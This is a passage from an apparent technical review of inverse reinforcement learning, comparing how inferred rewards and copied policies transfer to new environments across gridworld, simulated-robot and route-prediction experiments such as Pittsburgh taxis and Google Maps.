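| IRL, taking turns throughout | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| RIME, several environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |
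| BC, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL, one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |

With only one environment to learn from, copying beat IRL on both training sets. This fits the results from 2013, because the true reward here was also dense, with a random number for each of the 100 state-action pairs. The learner had no preference for simple rewards. Its reward was linear, but each state-action pair had its own one-hot feature and weight, so the only restriction was the cap on the length of the weight vector. The table therefore compares copying with nearly unrestricted IRL.

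On the uniformly diverse sets, most of the improvement came from the variety of environments, whether or not the method inferred a reward. RIME had a loss of 4.91, much closer to the best IRL result than to BC's 15.05. On the arbitrarily diverse sets, only the IRL learners that chose their environments did clearly better than copying. IRL that cycled through the environments was about level with BC, and RIME did worse than BC.

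The losses are also small in absolute terms. If the rewards were as large as the experiment allowed, the average reward per state-action pair would be about 0.087, or 8.7 over 100 steps. BC's loss of 0.15 on the uniformly diverse sets would be less than 2% of that total, even in the worst of 1,000 environments.

The names of the training sets are also easy to misread. For the uniformly diverse sets, Villin and colleagues aimed for a second principal angle of 0.79 radians between environments, but their search reached an average of only 0.03. The arbitrarily diverse sets averaged 0.57. Every method did better after training on the uniformly diverse sets, even though wider angles should help a learner that sees two environments. The average angle between pairs is evidently a poor measure of how much a method can learn from ten environments together.

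Losses were lowest when the learner skipped the initial round of turns, which the proof needs, and chose from the start. The learner could also plan its choices before seeing any demonstrations, using only the dynamics. With one version of the rule, planning ahead gave a loss of 12.64 on the arbitrarily diverse sets, compared with 12.40 when the learner updated its choices along the way. On those sets, most of the benefit came from knowing how the environments differed, rather than from reacting to the demonstrator.

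### Mazes with no way out

Villin and colleagues also tested the rule on sets of 100 mazes, each a 7×7 grid with the same starting cell. The demonstrator earned a reward for waiting in any of three goal cells. The learner that chose its mazes needed 20 demonstrations to reach the same worst-case loss as a learner that took the mazes in turn and saw 100. It had seen at most 20 mazes by then, so the result includes transfer to at least 80 new layouts. Planning all the choices in advance worked worse here than taking the mazes in turn.

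About a third of the mazes had no route to any goal, and the learner often chose one of these. When a soft-optimal demonstrator can't reach a goal but has room to move, it wanders at random, which shows that all the cells it can reach are worth the same. But Kleine Buening and colleagues considered unsolvable mazes uninformative. Their view may be closer to the truth for human demonstrators, since a person who sees that the walls block every goal might stop moving. A learner that expects random wandering could misread this as a preference for the cell where the person stopped.

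### Nonlinear rewards on new maps

In these experiments, the new environments had the same states as the old ones. A new map has new states, so the learner has to build the reward from features. *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011) tested which kinds of reward transfer to new maps.

The experiments used a 32×32 grid with coloured objects scattered over it. The reward was positive within three cells of an object of colour 1 if an object of colour 2 was within two cells, negative near colour 1 otherwise, and zero everywhere else. Let a be 1 within three cells of colour 1 and 0 elsewhere, and let b be 1 within two cells of colour 2 and 0 elsewhere. If the rewards are 1 and −1, the true reward is 2ab − a. No weighted sum of a and b can reproduce it, because being near colour 2 adds 2 to the reward near colour 1 and nothing elsewhere.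 If the designer had included the product ab as a feature, the reward would have been linear in the features, with two non-zero weights.

Levine and colleagues gave each method between 4 and 128 demonstrations of eight steps each. They then computed the best policy for each inferred reward, on the original map and on four new random ones, and measured its loss under the true reward. With 16 or more demonstrations, their Gaussian-process method did as well as the true reward, even on new maps. Linear maximum-entropy IRL improved with more data but still did worse. A third method, FIRL, builds its own features but assumes that the demonstrator never makes mistakes. It treated these mistakes as preferences and learned an overly complicated reward.

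A driving task showed why testing on new roads matters. The driver had to go as fast as possible, but no faster than twice the speed of traffic when within two car lengths of the police. When the features were yes-or-no measurements, the Gaussian-process method was only slightly better than the others on the original road but far better on new roads. The linear reward had used features that happened to correlate with good driving on the original road but not on the new ones.

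The Gaussian-process method did about as well with recordings of people as with simulated drivers. Levine and colleagues could measure this because the people were trying to follow a rule the researchers had chosen.

The method that transferred best had the more flexible reward class, but it was also biased towards simple rewards. It gave each feature a relevance weight and penalized large weights, so it favoured rewards that depend on few features and change smoothly with them. This kind of simplicity suited the tasks better than linearity did. Levine and colleagues say they chose tasks that would be hard for linear methods, and would expect linear methods to do about as well if good features were available. They compared their method only with other IRL methods, so the results don't show how well a copied policy would have done on the new maps.

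### Changing only the learner's preference

To test whether a simplicity prior helps, a researcher has to compare otherwise identical methods with and without it. *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* does this for maximum-entropy IRL, using a Laplace prior, which favours sparse weights. The prior improved the results on the coloured grids, but the reward was still linear, so it never became accurate. On the driving task, the paper's project page lists the version with the prior among the three best methods, which implies that it beat the version without.

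This is fairly direct evidence for a sparsity prior in a case where the true reward was sparse. With two colours, the grid had 128 yes-or-no features, such as whether an object of a given colour was less than five cells away, and the true reward depended on only a couple of them. With 12 colours, the grid had 768 features. The study didn't include a reward that depended on many features, where the same prior could have done harm.

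Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2014), in *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning*, added a sparsity prior to a copying method. Their classifier gives each action a score q(s,a) and picks the action with the highest score. If we treat the scores as the long-run values of the actions, they imply a reward,

q(s,a) − γ E[max_b q(s',b)].

For each recorded step, the method calculates q(s,a) − γ max_b q(s',b) using the observed next state. It adds the average absolute value of these numbers, multiplied by λ, to the classifier's loss. This term biases the classifier toward policies that would be optimal for a sparse reward, without any planning. Setting λ to zero leaves an ordinary classifier.

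The experiments compared a penalty weight of λ = 0.1 with no penalty (λ = 0) on 100 random problems, in which each action led to a cluster of neighbouring states, and on a simulated highway. In the random problems, one state in ten had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The penalty helped slightly when the learner had only the demonstrations, and it helped a lot in both tasks when the learner also had 100 short recordings of random behaviour.

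That larger gain can't be credited to sparsity alone. The penalty also draws on recordings of random behaviour, which show which states follow which actions, while the ordinary classifier can't use them. A fairer control would apply a penalty that doesn't favour sparsity, such as one on squared rewards, to the same recordings. The penalty also measures more than sparsity when outcomes are random. Suppose an action leads with equal odds to a state with a best score of 0 or to one with a best score of 10. With γ = 0.99 and a score of 4.95 for the action, the implied reward is zero, but every recorded step still adds 4.95 to the sum. The dynamics never changed, so the experiment tested learning from limited data rather than transfer.

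The same experiments show how much IRL relies on good planning. SCIRL and relative entropy IRL had done well in 2013 with exact planning, but in 2014 Piot and colleagues made them plan from recorded data. With only the demonstrations, the planning algorithm failed on the highway and on many of the larger random problems, so both methods did poorly. When the random recordings were available, SCIRL roughly matched the penalized classifier on the highway.

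None of these studies tested learners with and without a preference for sparsity on both sparse and dense true rewards, and then changed the dynamics. A small addition to Villin and colleagues' experiments would do this. In their mazes, three of the 245 state-action pairs had a reward, and the learner gave each pair its own weight with no preference for zeros. Adding an L1 penalty there would show how many demonstrations a correct prior saves, and adding it in their random environments, where every pair had a reward, would show how much a wrong prior worsens the results.

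## Experiments with simulated robots and neural-network rewards

A simulated robot's joint angles and speeds vary continuously, so a learner can't store its reward in a table or calculate the best policy exactly. Researchers represent the reward with a neural network and train a policy on it by trial and error. Many of the experiments use MuJoCo, a physics simulator whose standard tasks include making a four-legged "ant" or a two-legged "half-cheetah" run. The demonstrator is often a policy trained on the true reward, which the researchers hide from the learner and use to score the learner's policy. A poor score may mean that the learned reward is wrong, or that it is right but training failed to find a good policy for it.

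### A random environment, a maze and an ant

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on randomly generated environments small enough to solve exactly. Each had 16 states and four actions, with a reward of 1 for any action in one particular state and 0 otherwise. AIRL with a state-only reward recovered the true reward up to a constant. When the reward could also depend on the action, AIRL learned a shaped advantage instead. After the environment's dynamics were redrawn at random, the state-only reward still led to the best policy, while the action-dependent reward led to one only slightly better than acting at random.

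In the second test, a point had to get around a wall in a maze to reach a goal. The way around was on the left during training and on the right afterwards. Only AIRL's state-only reward consistently led a new policy to the goal. The action-dependent rewards encouraged the old route, which the wall now blocked.

The third test changed the robot. The demonstrator was an ant that ran sideways on four working legs. Fu and colleagues then shrank and disabled its two front legs, so it had to turn to face forward and crawl on its hind legs. The scores are averages of five runs. GAN-GCL is a related method that classifies whole trajectories.

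| Method | Score with two disabled legs |
|---|---|
| New policy trained on the true reward | 315.5 |
| New policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward | 130.3 |
| New policy trained on GAN-GCL's state-only reward | −43.4 |
| New policy trained on GAN-GCL's action-dependent reward | −44.8 |
| GAIL's policy from the original ant | −58.8 |

AIRL's state-only reward closed about half the gap in score between the copied policy and a policy trained on the true reward. With AIRL's action-dependent reward, the ant didn't move forward at all. This comparison is the most informative because it changes only what the reward may depend on. Restricting the reward to states isn't sufficient, though. GAN-GCL also failed with a state-only reward, probably because it had learned little on the undamaged ant, where it scored 460.6 against the demonstrator's 1,537.9.

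The comparison with copying is weaker evidence. The copied policy, which came from GAIL, not BC, was run on the damaged ant without further training, while the policies that used learned rewards were trained on the damaged ant. The copied policy's low score shows mainly that a four-legged gait doesn't work on two legs. Continuing to train GAIL on the damaged ant with the old demonstrations would have been a stronger baseline.

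Toyer, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation*, object that the demonstrator's goal in most MuJoCo tasks is trivial, just to run forward. A reward that depends only on the state suits that goal well. The result has held up in later work, at least for similar tasks. The 2024 re-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, which did include BC, also found good transfer to new mazes and altered ants when they trained the reward with PPO.

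The restriction can be costly when nothing changes. Fu and colleagues also gave each method 50 demonstrations on four standard tasks and scored it in the original environment:

| Method | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL, state-only reward | −221.5 | 1,089.3 | 136.4 | 891.9 |
| AIRL, action-dependent reward | −204.7 | 1,238.6 | 139.1 | 1,839.8 |
| GAIL | −226.0 | 1,358.7 | 140.2 | 1,642.8 |
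| Demonstrator | −179.6 | 1,537.9 | 141.1 | 1,811.2 |

The state-only reward did slightly worse on three tasks and lost about half the score on the half-cheetah. One possible reason is that the half-cheetah's true reward isn't state-only. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, describe the reward in a later version of this task as essentially linear in the observation, the action and the next observation.

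### Limiting the information in a reward

A state-only reward can still be an arbitrarily complicated function of the state. Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*, limit how much information about the state the reward can use. An encoder network first turns each state s into a random code z, drawn from a normal distribution whose mean and spread depend on s. The reward network receives only z. The codes must satisfy

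average over s of KL[E(z | s) ‖ r(z)] ≤ I_c,

where E(z | s) is the distribution of codes for state s, r(z) is a fixed standard normal distribution and I_c is the information budget. The average covers equal numbers of states from the demonstrator and the learner. If every state has the code distribution r(z), the divergence is zero, and the code carries no information about the state. In general, the left side is an upper bound on the mutual information between state and code, which measures how much the code reveals about the state on average.

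Suppose the code is a single number that indicates which half of a maze the agent is in. For a mean μ and standard deviation σ, the divergence is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²). If the means are −1 and 1 and both standard deviations are 1, the divergence is 0.5. The codes for the two halves overlap, so the best guess of the half from the code is right only 84% of the time. Means of −3 and 3 with standard deviations of 0.1 would make the halves almost impossible to confuse, but would raise the divergence to 6.3. When the divergence is limited to 0.5, the encoder has to blur most distinctions between states, and training tends to preserve the ones that best separate the demonstrator from the learner.

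To enforce the budget, Peng and colleagues add a penalty to the discriminator's loss:

β × (average divergence − I_c).

Training raises β when the divergence is over budget and lowers it, though never below zero, when the divergence is under budget. The discriminator needs one bit to tell the demonstrator and learner apart perfectly, so a budget below one bit prevents it from doing so. In VAIRL, the version built on AIRL, the reward g and the shaping term h have separate encoders, and the budget covers both.

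This simplicity prior favours rewards that need little information about the state, rather than sparse or linear rewards. However, when Peng and colleagues train a policy, they use the mean of the code instead of a random draw. The mean is a deterministic function of the state, so the reward can distinguish states more finely than the information limit implies.

The transfer experiments used two mazes, the C-maze from the AIRL experiments and a harder S-maze with two internal walls. Each method learned a reward in one maze, then used it to train a new policy in that maze's mirror image. The scores are averages and standard deviations over five runs. VAIL adds the same information limit to GAIL. A gradient penalty discourages steep changes in the discriminator's output.

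| Reward learned by | Mirrored C-maze | Mirrored S-maze |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | −5.1 | 153.2 |
| VAIRL with gradient penalty | −9.18 ± 0.4 | 156.5 ± 5.6 |
| VAIRL | −10.0 ± 2.2 | 74.0 ± 38.7 |
| VAIRL with β = 0 | −25.5 ± 7.2 | 62.3 ± 33.2 |
| AIRL with gradient penalty | −9.14 ± 0.4 | −0.14 ± 0.3 |
| AIRL | −15.3 ± 7.8 | −0.2 ± 0.1 |
| VAIL | −65.6 ± 18.9 | 20.8 ± 39.7 |
| GAIL | −24.6 ± 7.2 | 1.0 ± 1.3 |

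Setting β to zero removes the information penalty but keeps the encoders and their noise, so comparing the two plain VAIRL rows is nearly a direct test of a complexity limit. In the C-maze, the penalty raised the score from −25.5 to −10.0, much more than the variation between runs would explain. In the S-maze, the score rose from 62.3 to 74.0, which is well within that variation.

A gradient penalty also simplifies the reward, by favouring smooth functions. In the C-maze, it worked as well without the information limit as with it. In the S-maze, the two together matched the demonstrator, but Peng and colleagues don't report the gradient penalty with noisy encoders and β = 0, so it is unknown how much the information limit contributed. Adding the limit to GAIL, which has no separate shaping term, made transfer much worse in the C-maze.

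The scores also reflect both how well a reward was learned and how well it transferred. Peng and colleagues say that AIRL was too unstable to learn a meaningful reward in the S-maze, so its score of about zero in the mirrored maze is weak evidence about transfer. They designed the limit to steady adversarial training, because a discriminator that distinguishes demonstrations from the policy's behavior too well doesn't show the policy how to improve. The limit also helped when the environment stayed the same. When a simulated humanoid learned a backflip from one recording, the average joint error was 0.74 radians with GAIL and 0.36 with VAIL. Rewards learned with the limit may therefore transfer better partly because they were better in the original maze.

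### Rewards that overfit the demonstrated paths

Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *BC-IRL*, argue that maximum-entropy methods, including AIRL, overfit their rewards to the demonstrations. These methods minimize

−E[R(τ_E)] + log ∫ exp R(τ) dτ,

where R(τ) is the total reward of a trajectory τ and τ_E is a demonstrated one. The first term falls as the demonstrated paths gain reward, and the second falls as all other paths lose it. With few demonstrations, a neural network can do both by giving a high reward in a narrow band around the demonstrated paths and a uniformly low one elsewhere. A new policy that starts outside the band then has no indication of which way to go.

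Szot and colleagues illustrated this with a point moving to a goal in the centre of a plane. From four demonstrations, AIRL learned a reward that was high along an X through the goal and low elsewhere. Their own method learned a reward that rose steadily toward the centre from every direction.

BC-IRL trains the reward in two nested steps. In the inner step, PPO improves the policy slightly under the current reward. In the outer step, the method measures how far the new policy's actions are from the demonstrator's in the demonstrated states, using the same squared error as BC. It then applies the chain rule through the policy update to calculate how a small change in each reward parameter would have changed that error. It adjusts the reward to reduce the error, then repeats both steps.

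The policy update uses states that the policy reached while exploring, so the reward has to guide the policy in those states, even where there are no demonstrations. The method requires a reinforcement-learning algorithm that is differentiable with respect to the reward, which rules out SAC.

Szot and colleagues then trained new policies from starting positions outside the original range. The average distance from the goal was 0.04 with BC-IRL's reward, 0.53 with AIRL's, and 0.36 with a maximum-entropy method that computed the integral exactly. But when they trained the policy on AIRL's reward for three times as long, its distance fell to 0.08. The arms of the X cross near the goal, so the best policy under AIRL's reward was roughly right, but the original training was too short to find it.

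The same problem appeared with hand-written rewards in a version with an obstacle. A policy trained with a reward only at the goal, which is the simplest description of the task, got no closer to the goal. A hand-written reward for each reduction in distance to the goal worked better than the reward BC-IRL had learned. The proofs about transfer assume a planner that finds the best policy, so a sparse reward and its shaped versions count as equally good, but a policy that learns by trial and error may need the shaping.

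The main test used a simulated robot arm with seven joints. Szot and colleagues gave each method 100 demonstrations of reaching goals inside a cube with 20-centimetre sides. They then tested the methods on goals in larger cubes, counting a trial as a success if the arm ended within 10 centimetres of the goal. They used the frozen rewards to train new policies on the new goals, while the copied policies received no further training. The table gives average success rates over three random seeds.

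| Method | 25 cm cube | 40 cm cube | 55 cm cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL's reward, new policy | 100% | 100% | 76% |
| AIRL's reward, new policy | 96% | 94% | 34% |
| BC-IRL's original policy | 94% | 70% | 48% |
| AIRL's original policy | 89% | 57% | 38% |
| BC | 86% | 56% | 35% |
| GAIL | 88% | 58% | 37% |

In the 40-centimetre cube, training a new policy on AIRL's reward worked much better than reusing AIRL's old policy or copying the demonstrations with BC. In the largest cube, it worked no better than either, though BC-IRL's reward still worked well. The results were similar when the test goals excluded the original cube.

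This experiment gives better evidence than the ant test that learning rewards works better than copying behavior, because it compares against BC and shows how the advantage changes with distance from the demonstrations. It doesn't show that simpler rewards transfer better. Both AIRL and BC-IRL used neural-network rewards that depended only on the state, so the difference in their results came from how they trained those rewards. The experiment also didn't change the dynamics.

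BC-IRL's advantage was smaller when the point had to avoid an obstacle. From new starting positions, its average distance from the goal was 0.79, compared with 0.83 for exact maximum-entropy IRL. Even from the original positions, a new policy trained on BC-IRL's reward ended 0.62 from the goal, while the policy trained alongside that reward had ended 0.08 away.

### Few runs and uneven baselines

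These averages come from few runs. Fu and colleagues used five per score, as did Peng and colleagues, and Szot and colleagues used three in the arm task. Even if two methods are equally good, a given one will win all three runs an eighth of the time. Large gaps, such as 76% against 34%, are unlikely to be due to chance, but small ones may be. The small number of tasks is a greater limitation, because more runs with the ant cannot show whether the result would hold for a robot with a less obvious goal.

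The experiments also differ in which copied policies, if any, were transferred. Fu and colleagues transferred a GAIL policy, while Szot and colleagues transferred policies from both BC and GAIL. Peng and colleagues trained new policies in the mirrored mazes even for GAIL, using its discriminator as a reward, so their maze scores include no copied policy.

In *oIRL*, Venuto, Precup and colleagues (2020) divide behaviour into a few sub-policies, each with its own state-only reward, on the theory that simpler parts will transfer better. But they tested transfer by moving the trained policy directly to the new environment, without using the reward to train a new policy.

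On a simulated ant with one shortened leg, AIRL's policy scored 134.3, the version with two sub-policies scored 122.6, and the version with four scored 167.1. Training on the true reward gave a score of 335.4. On an ant with legs twice as long, all three transferred policies scored between −11.6 and 4.7, while training on the true reward gave 142.9. Dividing the behaviour into sub-policies helped more consistently in harder tasks that combined walking with navigating a maze or pushing a block.

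AIRL's score of 134.3 comes from a transferred policy on a differently damaged ant, so it does not replicate the similar score of 130.3 that Fu and colleagues reported. If anything, it suggests that a learned policy can still work after a milder injury without retraining. How badly a copied policy performs depends heavily on how much the researchers change the environment.

### Rewards that fail with a new policy

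A learned reward can fail to train a new policy even if the environment stays the same. McKinney and colleagues tested this by freezing learned rewards, discarding the policies trained alongside them and training new policies from scratch. The rewards were learned from simulated preferences between pairs of short recordings, not from demonstrations, so the results apply to IRL only by analogy. But many IRL methods also train a reward and a policy together, and good behaviour by that policy doesn't show that a new policy could learn from the same reward.

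In the half-cheetah task, they trained the original policy for 1 million to 8 million steps while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. Longer training improved the original policy but worsened the new policies trained on the learned rewards. For each training length, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each, which is a more thorough test than most of the transfer experiments.

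They attribute this to the preference data, which contain little about how to get from bad behaviour to good because a skilled policy behaves well most of the time. A new policy behaves badly at first, which is when the reward is least reliable. They did not find this effect of longer training in small tabular environments.

A second experiment had two rooms joined by a doorway, with a true reward for staying in the inner room. The original policy rarely left that room, so the data hardly covered the outer one. A single neural network sometimes gave states in the outer room a higher reward than any state in the inner room, so some new policies earned almost nothing. Averaging five networks reduced these errors, because networks trained on different samples of the data rarely made the same ones. New policies then did at least as well as the originals. Averaging had little effect on the original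 policies, so testing only those would not have shown the benefit.

The ambiguity of behaviour isn't the only cause of such failures, because a network trained on correct rewards can still predict the wrong ones in situations outside its data. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) trained networks to predict the true reward for each of an expert's moves in small grids. One network matched the true reward closely in the original grid but relied on a misleading cue. Adding a second goal block distorted its outputs, though they still led to a good policy. In another changed grid, the same kind of error would have sent an agent to an object that destroyed the goal, earning nothing.

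Later results are more encouraging. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method for correcting an imperfect reward with feedback. New policies trained on the repaired rewards performed nearly as well as possible in simulations of traffic control, blood-glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In the glucose task, however, performance got worse when the new policy trained for much longer than the policies used during the repair. The researchers recommend training for about the same number of steps as before. This limit makes the reward less useful for training a better policy later with more computing power, which is one reason to keep a reward.

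### Changing one thing at a time

The MAGICAL benchmark tests more varied goals than running forward. Toyer and colleagues built eight tasks in which a robot with a gripper moves coloured blocks on a flat surface. One task is to push every block that matches the colour of a marked region into that region, and another is to arrange the blocks in a line. People gave ten demonstrations of each task, all from the same starting arrangement, and the learner saw only images. The researchers tried to choose starting arrangements from which a human observer could work out the goal.

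They then varied one aspect of the scene at a time. The table gives scores averaged over the tasks, with five seeds per task. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is what a robot gets by doing nothing.

| Test | BC | GAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Original arrangement | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Slightly shifted positions | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| New layout | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| New colours | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| New shapes | 0.52 | 0.60 |

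Both methods depended heavily on the positions of objects. In one task, the robot always drove in a similar forward arc, wherever it started. New colours also caused problems, and sometimes made the robot freeze even when colour was irrelevant to the goal. Training on several tasks together didn't reliably help, and often made results worse.

These failures don't show that an inferred reward would have done better. Toyer and colleagues tried apprenticeship learning, introduced by Abbeel and Ng, but it performed poorly on most tasks, and they didn't retrain policies on learned rewards in the changed scenes. A reward network would have faced much of the same ambiguity. If the red block always ends up in the same part of the image, a reward for red pixels there fits the demonstrations as well as a reward for matching colours, and could be simpler if the features are pixels.

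Robots that copied behavior without using a reward sometimes did better with a better description of the scene. When the task was to drive into a marked region, robots that saw the scene from their own position often learned to turn until they faced the region and then drive forward, which also worked when the region was in a new place. Robots that saw the whole surface from a fixed viewpoint often spun around or got stuck in a corner. A simple policy can therefore also transfer if its inputs describe the task in a suitable way.

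### New combinations and new bodies

*ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) tested transfer when both the dynamics and the goal change. Suppose a learner has seen a robot run slowly on a slippery floor and fast on a rough one, and now has to run fast on the slippery floor, a combination it has not seen. ConTraIRL trains one encoder to respond to the dynamics but not the goal, and another to do the reverse. Its reward measures how closely the learner's state resembles the expert's in both respects.

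The tests used the ant, the half-cheetah, a two-legged walker and a swimmer. An earlier method, TraIRL, which uses a single shared description of the state, reached 96% to 98% of the expert's score when only the dynamics changed. When the goal changed too, TraIRL reached 50% to 57%, and ConTraIRL reached 93% to 97%. Replacing ConTraIRL's two encoders with one cut its score on the ant from 93% to 27%. In a harder simulation, where a robot arm helped a person eat, drink or scratch an itch, ConTraIRL succeeded in 62% of attempts and the next best method in 31%.

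These results support separating goals from dynamics, but they don't test a reward learned only in old environments, because each method normally received 20% of the states from one expert run in the new environment. ConTraIRL also kept adjusting its reward in the new environment, and its reward takes a label for the dynamics as an input. The next table shows how the half-cheetah results changed when Gui and colleagues reduced the number of expert states. SFM matches the expert's states without learning an explicit reward, and PCIL uses similarity to the expert as its reward.

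| Expert states from the new setting | 20% | 10% | 5% | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConTraIRL | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| PCIL | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| SFM | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| TraIRL | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

A score of 1 means performance equal to the expert's. Without any expert states from the new combination, every method failed. With 20%, SFM did nearly as well as ConTraIRL and much better than TraIRL, although it learned no explicit reward. A method that keeps training to match the expert in the new environment is a harder baseline to beat than a copied policy with no further training.

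Transferring a learned reward to a different robot body is an even harder test. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) says that learned rewards could generalize across robot platforms that tackle similar problems. Tests on altered versions of the simulated ant address this only partly, because the ant keeps the same general form and a similar state representation.

Gui and colleagues describe XIRL, a 2022 method that learns a visual representation of task progress intended to be the same for different bodies. Its reward is based on the distance to goal states in that representation. The formula is simple, but it can guide a new robot only if the representation also fits how that robot does the task.

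## Tests on real-world data: routes, robot footsteps and household choices

Nobody knows a real person's true reward, so researchers hide some of the recorded behavior from the learner and check whether the inferred reward predicts it. Success rules out a reward that fits only the training cases, but it is evidence for the reward and the assumed planner together, not for the reward alone. How well this tests transfer depends on how the hidden cases differ from the training cases. Predicting behavior under a government policy that nobody has lived under is a much stricter test than predicting a trip to a new destination on familiar roads.

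Disagreement between people also limits how accurate any prediction can be. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) asked 21 students to choose among seven routes between the same two places in six situations, such as rush hour or after snow. No route attracted more than eight students in any situation, and only six students kept to one route in all six. A model that predicts the same route for everyone would be wrong about most of these students, even if it described the typical driver perfectly.

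### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) used GPS to record 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers over about three months and more than 100,000 miles of driving. Their paper, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treated the road network as a deterministic environment with over 300,000 road segments as states. A route's reward was the negative of a weighted sum of 22 features, which measured the miles driven on each type of road, in each speed class and on roads with each number of lanes, and counted the turns of each kind. All drivers shared one set of weights, and only the destination changed from trip to trip.

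The model's weights were fitted to 20% of the usable trips and tested on the other 7,403. The model received the start and end of each trip and had to predict the route. The table compares maximum-entropy IRL with two other IRL methods and a planner that always takes the fastest route.

| Method | Distance shared with the actual route | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
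| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Boltzmann-rational choices | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 78.8% | 53.0% |

A linear reward with 22 features matched about ten more trips in every hundred than travel time alone. The choice of planner mattered too. Maximum margin planning chooses costs that make the driver's route clearly better than every alternative, which fails when drivers are inconsistent. The Boltzmann model can give equally good routes different probabilities. Suppose three routes are equally good, and two of them begin on the same road. A Boltzmann-rational driver chooses between the two first roads with equal probability, so the two routes that share a road get 25% each and the third gets 50%. Maximum-entropy IRL gives each route a third.

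None of these methods copies actions. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* adds a comparison with methods that do, using Markov models that predict each turn from what drivers did before at the same intersection, which is behavioral cloning with a lookup table. Ziebart and colleagues trained on 80% of the trips and tested on the rest.

| Method | Turns predicted | Distance shared | Trips at least 90% matched |
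|---|---|---|---|
| Copied turns, best Markov model | 86.2% | 62.5% | 30.1% |
| Fastest route | – | 72.5% | 44.0% |
| Inferred costs | 93.2% | 82.6% | 61.0% |

A modest lead in accuracy on single turns became a large one on whole routes. If a trip has ten real choices and errors are independent, a model that is right 86.2% of the time gets all ten right on 23% of trips, while one that is right 93.2% of the time does so on 49%.

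The copying model became less accurate when it was given the driver's destination. It predicted 85.8% of turns when the whole map was treated as a single destination, but only 59.3% when Ziebart and colleagues divided the map into four million possible destinations, because the record contained few or no earlier trips through a given intersection to the same tiny area. The inferred costs avoid this problem because they are the same for every destination. Each trip therefore adds evidence about all the others, and the planner can apply the costs to a new address.

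This is good evidence that rewards transfer to new goals better than a table of copied turns. It is weaker evidence against copying in general, because the Markov models had no road features and no map of where each road leads. A classifier with both would have been a fairer comparison. Part of the improvement came from planning alone. The fastest-route planner, which used a map but no learned preferences, raised the share of matched trips from 30.1% to 44.0%, and learning preferences raised it to 61.0%.

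Another test measured how well the models predicted a driver's destination partway through a trip. After a fifth of the trip, predictions from inferred costs were off by 5.8 kilometres on average, compared with 8.5 for the best Markov model and 7.3 for Predestination, a system that assumes only that people take efficient routes. By 60% of the trip, Predestination was slightly more accurate than the model using inferred costs, with an average error of 4.5 kilometres against 4.7.

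The second paper's reward was also much more complex. Besides the shared road features, it gave every road segment its own adjustable weight, with a penalty on squared weights to keep them small. It matched 61.0% of trips, against 53.0% for the 22-feature reward, although the fastest-route planner scored almost the same in both papers. But the second model also learned from four times the share of trips and used traffic reports and the time of day. Leaving out both the reports and the time of day lowered its accuracy on turns from 93.2% to 91.0%. Comparing the two papers therefore can't show whether separate weights for each road segment helped.

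### Did the simplest reward win in Google Maps?

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) does separate these effects. Its researchers used 110 million trips for training and 10 million for validation, which people had made with navigation switched on over two weeks. They split the trips by date, so the test covers new trips on the same roads. The worldwide network had about 200 million states. They compared three kinds of reward:

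- **Linear.** A weighted sum of road features such as predicted travel time, distance, surface and road type, with 3,900 parameters worldwide.
- **Neural network.** A small network that takes road features as its input, with 144,000 parameters.
- **Sparse per-road.** A separate adjustment for each road segment, with an L1 penalty that pushes most adjustments to zero. This has 360 million parameters.

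A fourth version added the per-road adjustments to the network's output. Training started from a hand-tuned baseline that combined travel time with penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads.

The researchers also fitted each reward under four models of how drivers plan. Maximum margin planning assumes the driver takes the best route. The researchers' own method, receding horizon inverse planning (RHIP), assumes the driver chooses with some randomness for a limited number of steps and takes the best route from there. Bayesian IRL corresponds to one random step and maximum-entropy IRL to an unlimited number. The table gives the share of driving routes in nine test cities that the planner matched exactly.

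| Assumed planner | Linear | Network | Per-road | Network and per-road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin planning | 42.4% | 42.4% | 48.5% | 46.8% |
| Bayesian IRL | 45.2% | 46.2% | 49.0% | 49.9% |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 45.2% | 45.4% | 49.2% | 50.1% |
| RHIP | 45.5% | 46.3% | 49.3% | 50.3% |

The fastest route matched 40.3% of trips and the hand-tuned baseline 42.7%. Under every planner, rewards with per-road adjustments beat both rewards built only from general features, including the simplest, usually by three to six percentage points. Except for maximum margin planning, the choice of planner changed the result by less than one percentage point. Results for mopeds and scooters were broadly similar, with the best reward raising exact matches from 44.8% to 55.6%. Worldwide, the largest model matched 49.6% of driving routes, compared with 42.8% for the hand-tuned baseline.

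Whether this counts against simplicity depends on what "simple" means. The per-road reward has by far the most parameters, but it also has a sparsity penalty, so it amounts to a general rule with a list of exceptions. The researchers didn't report a version without the penalty, so the experiment can't show whether sparsity helped.

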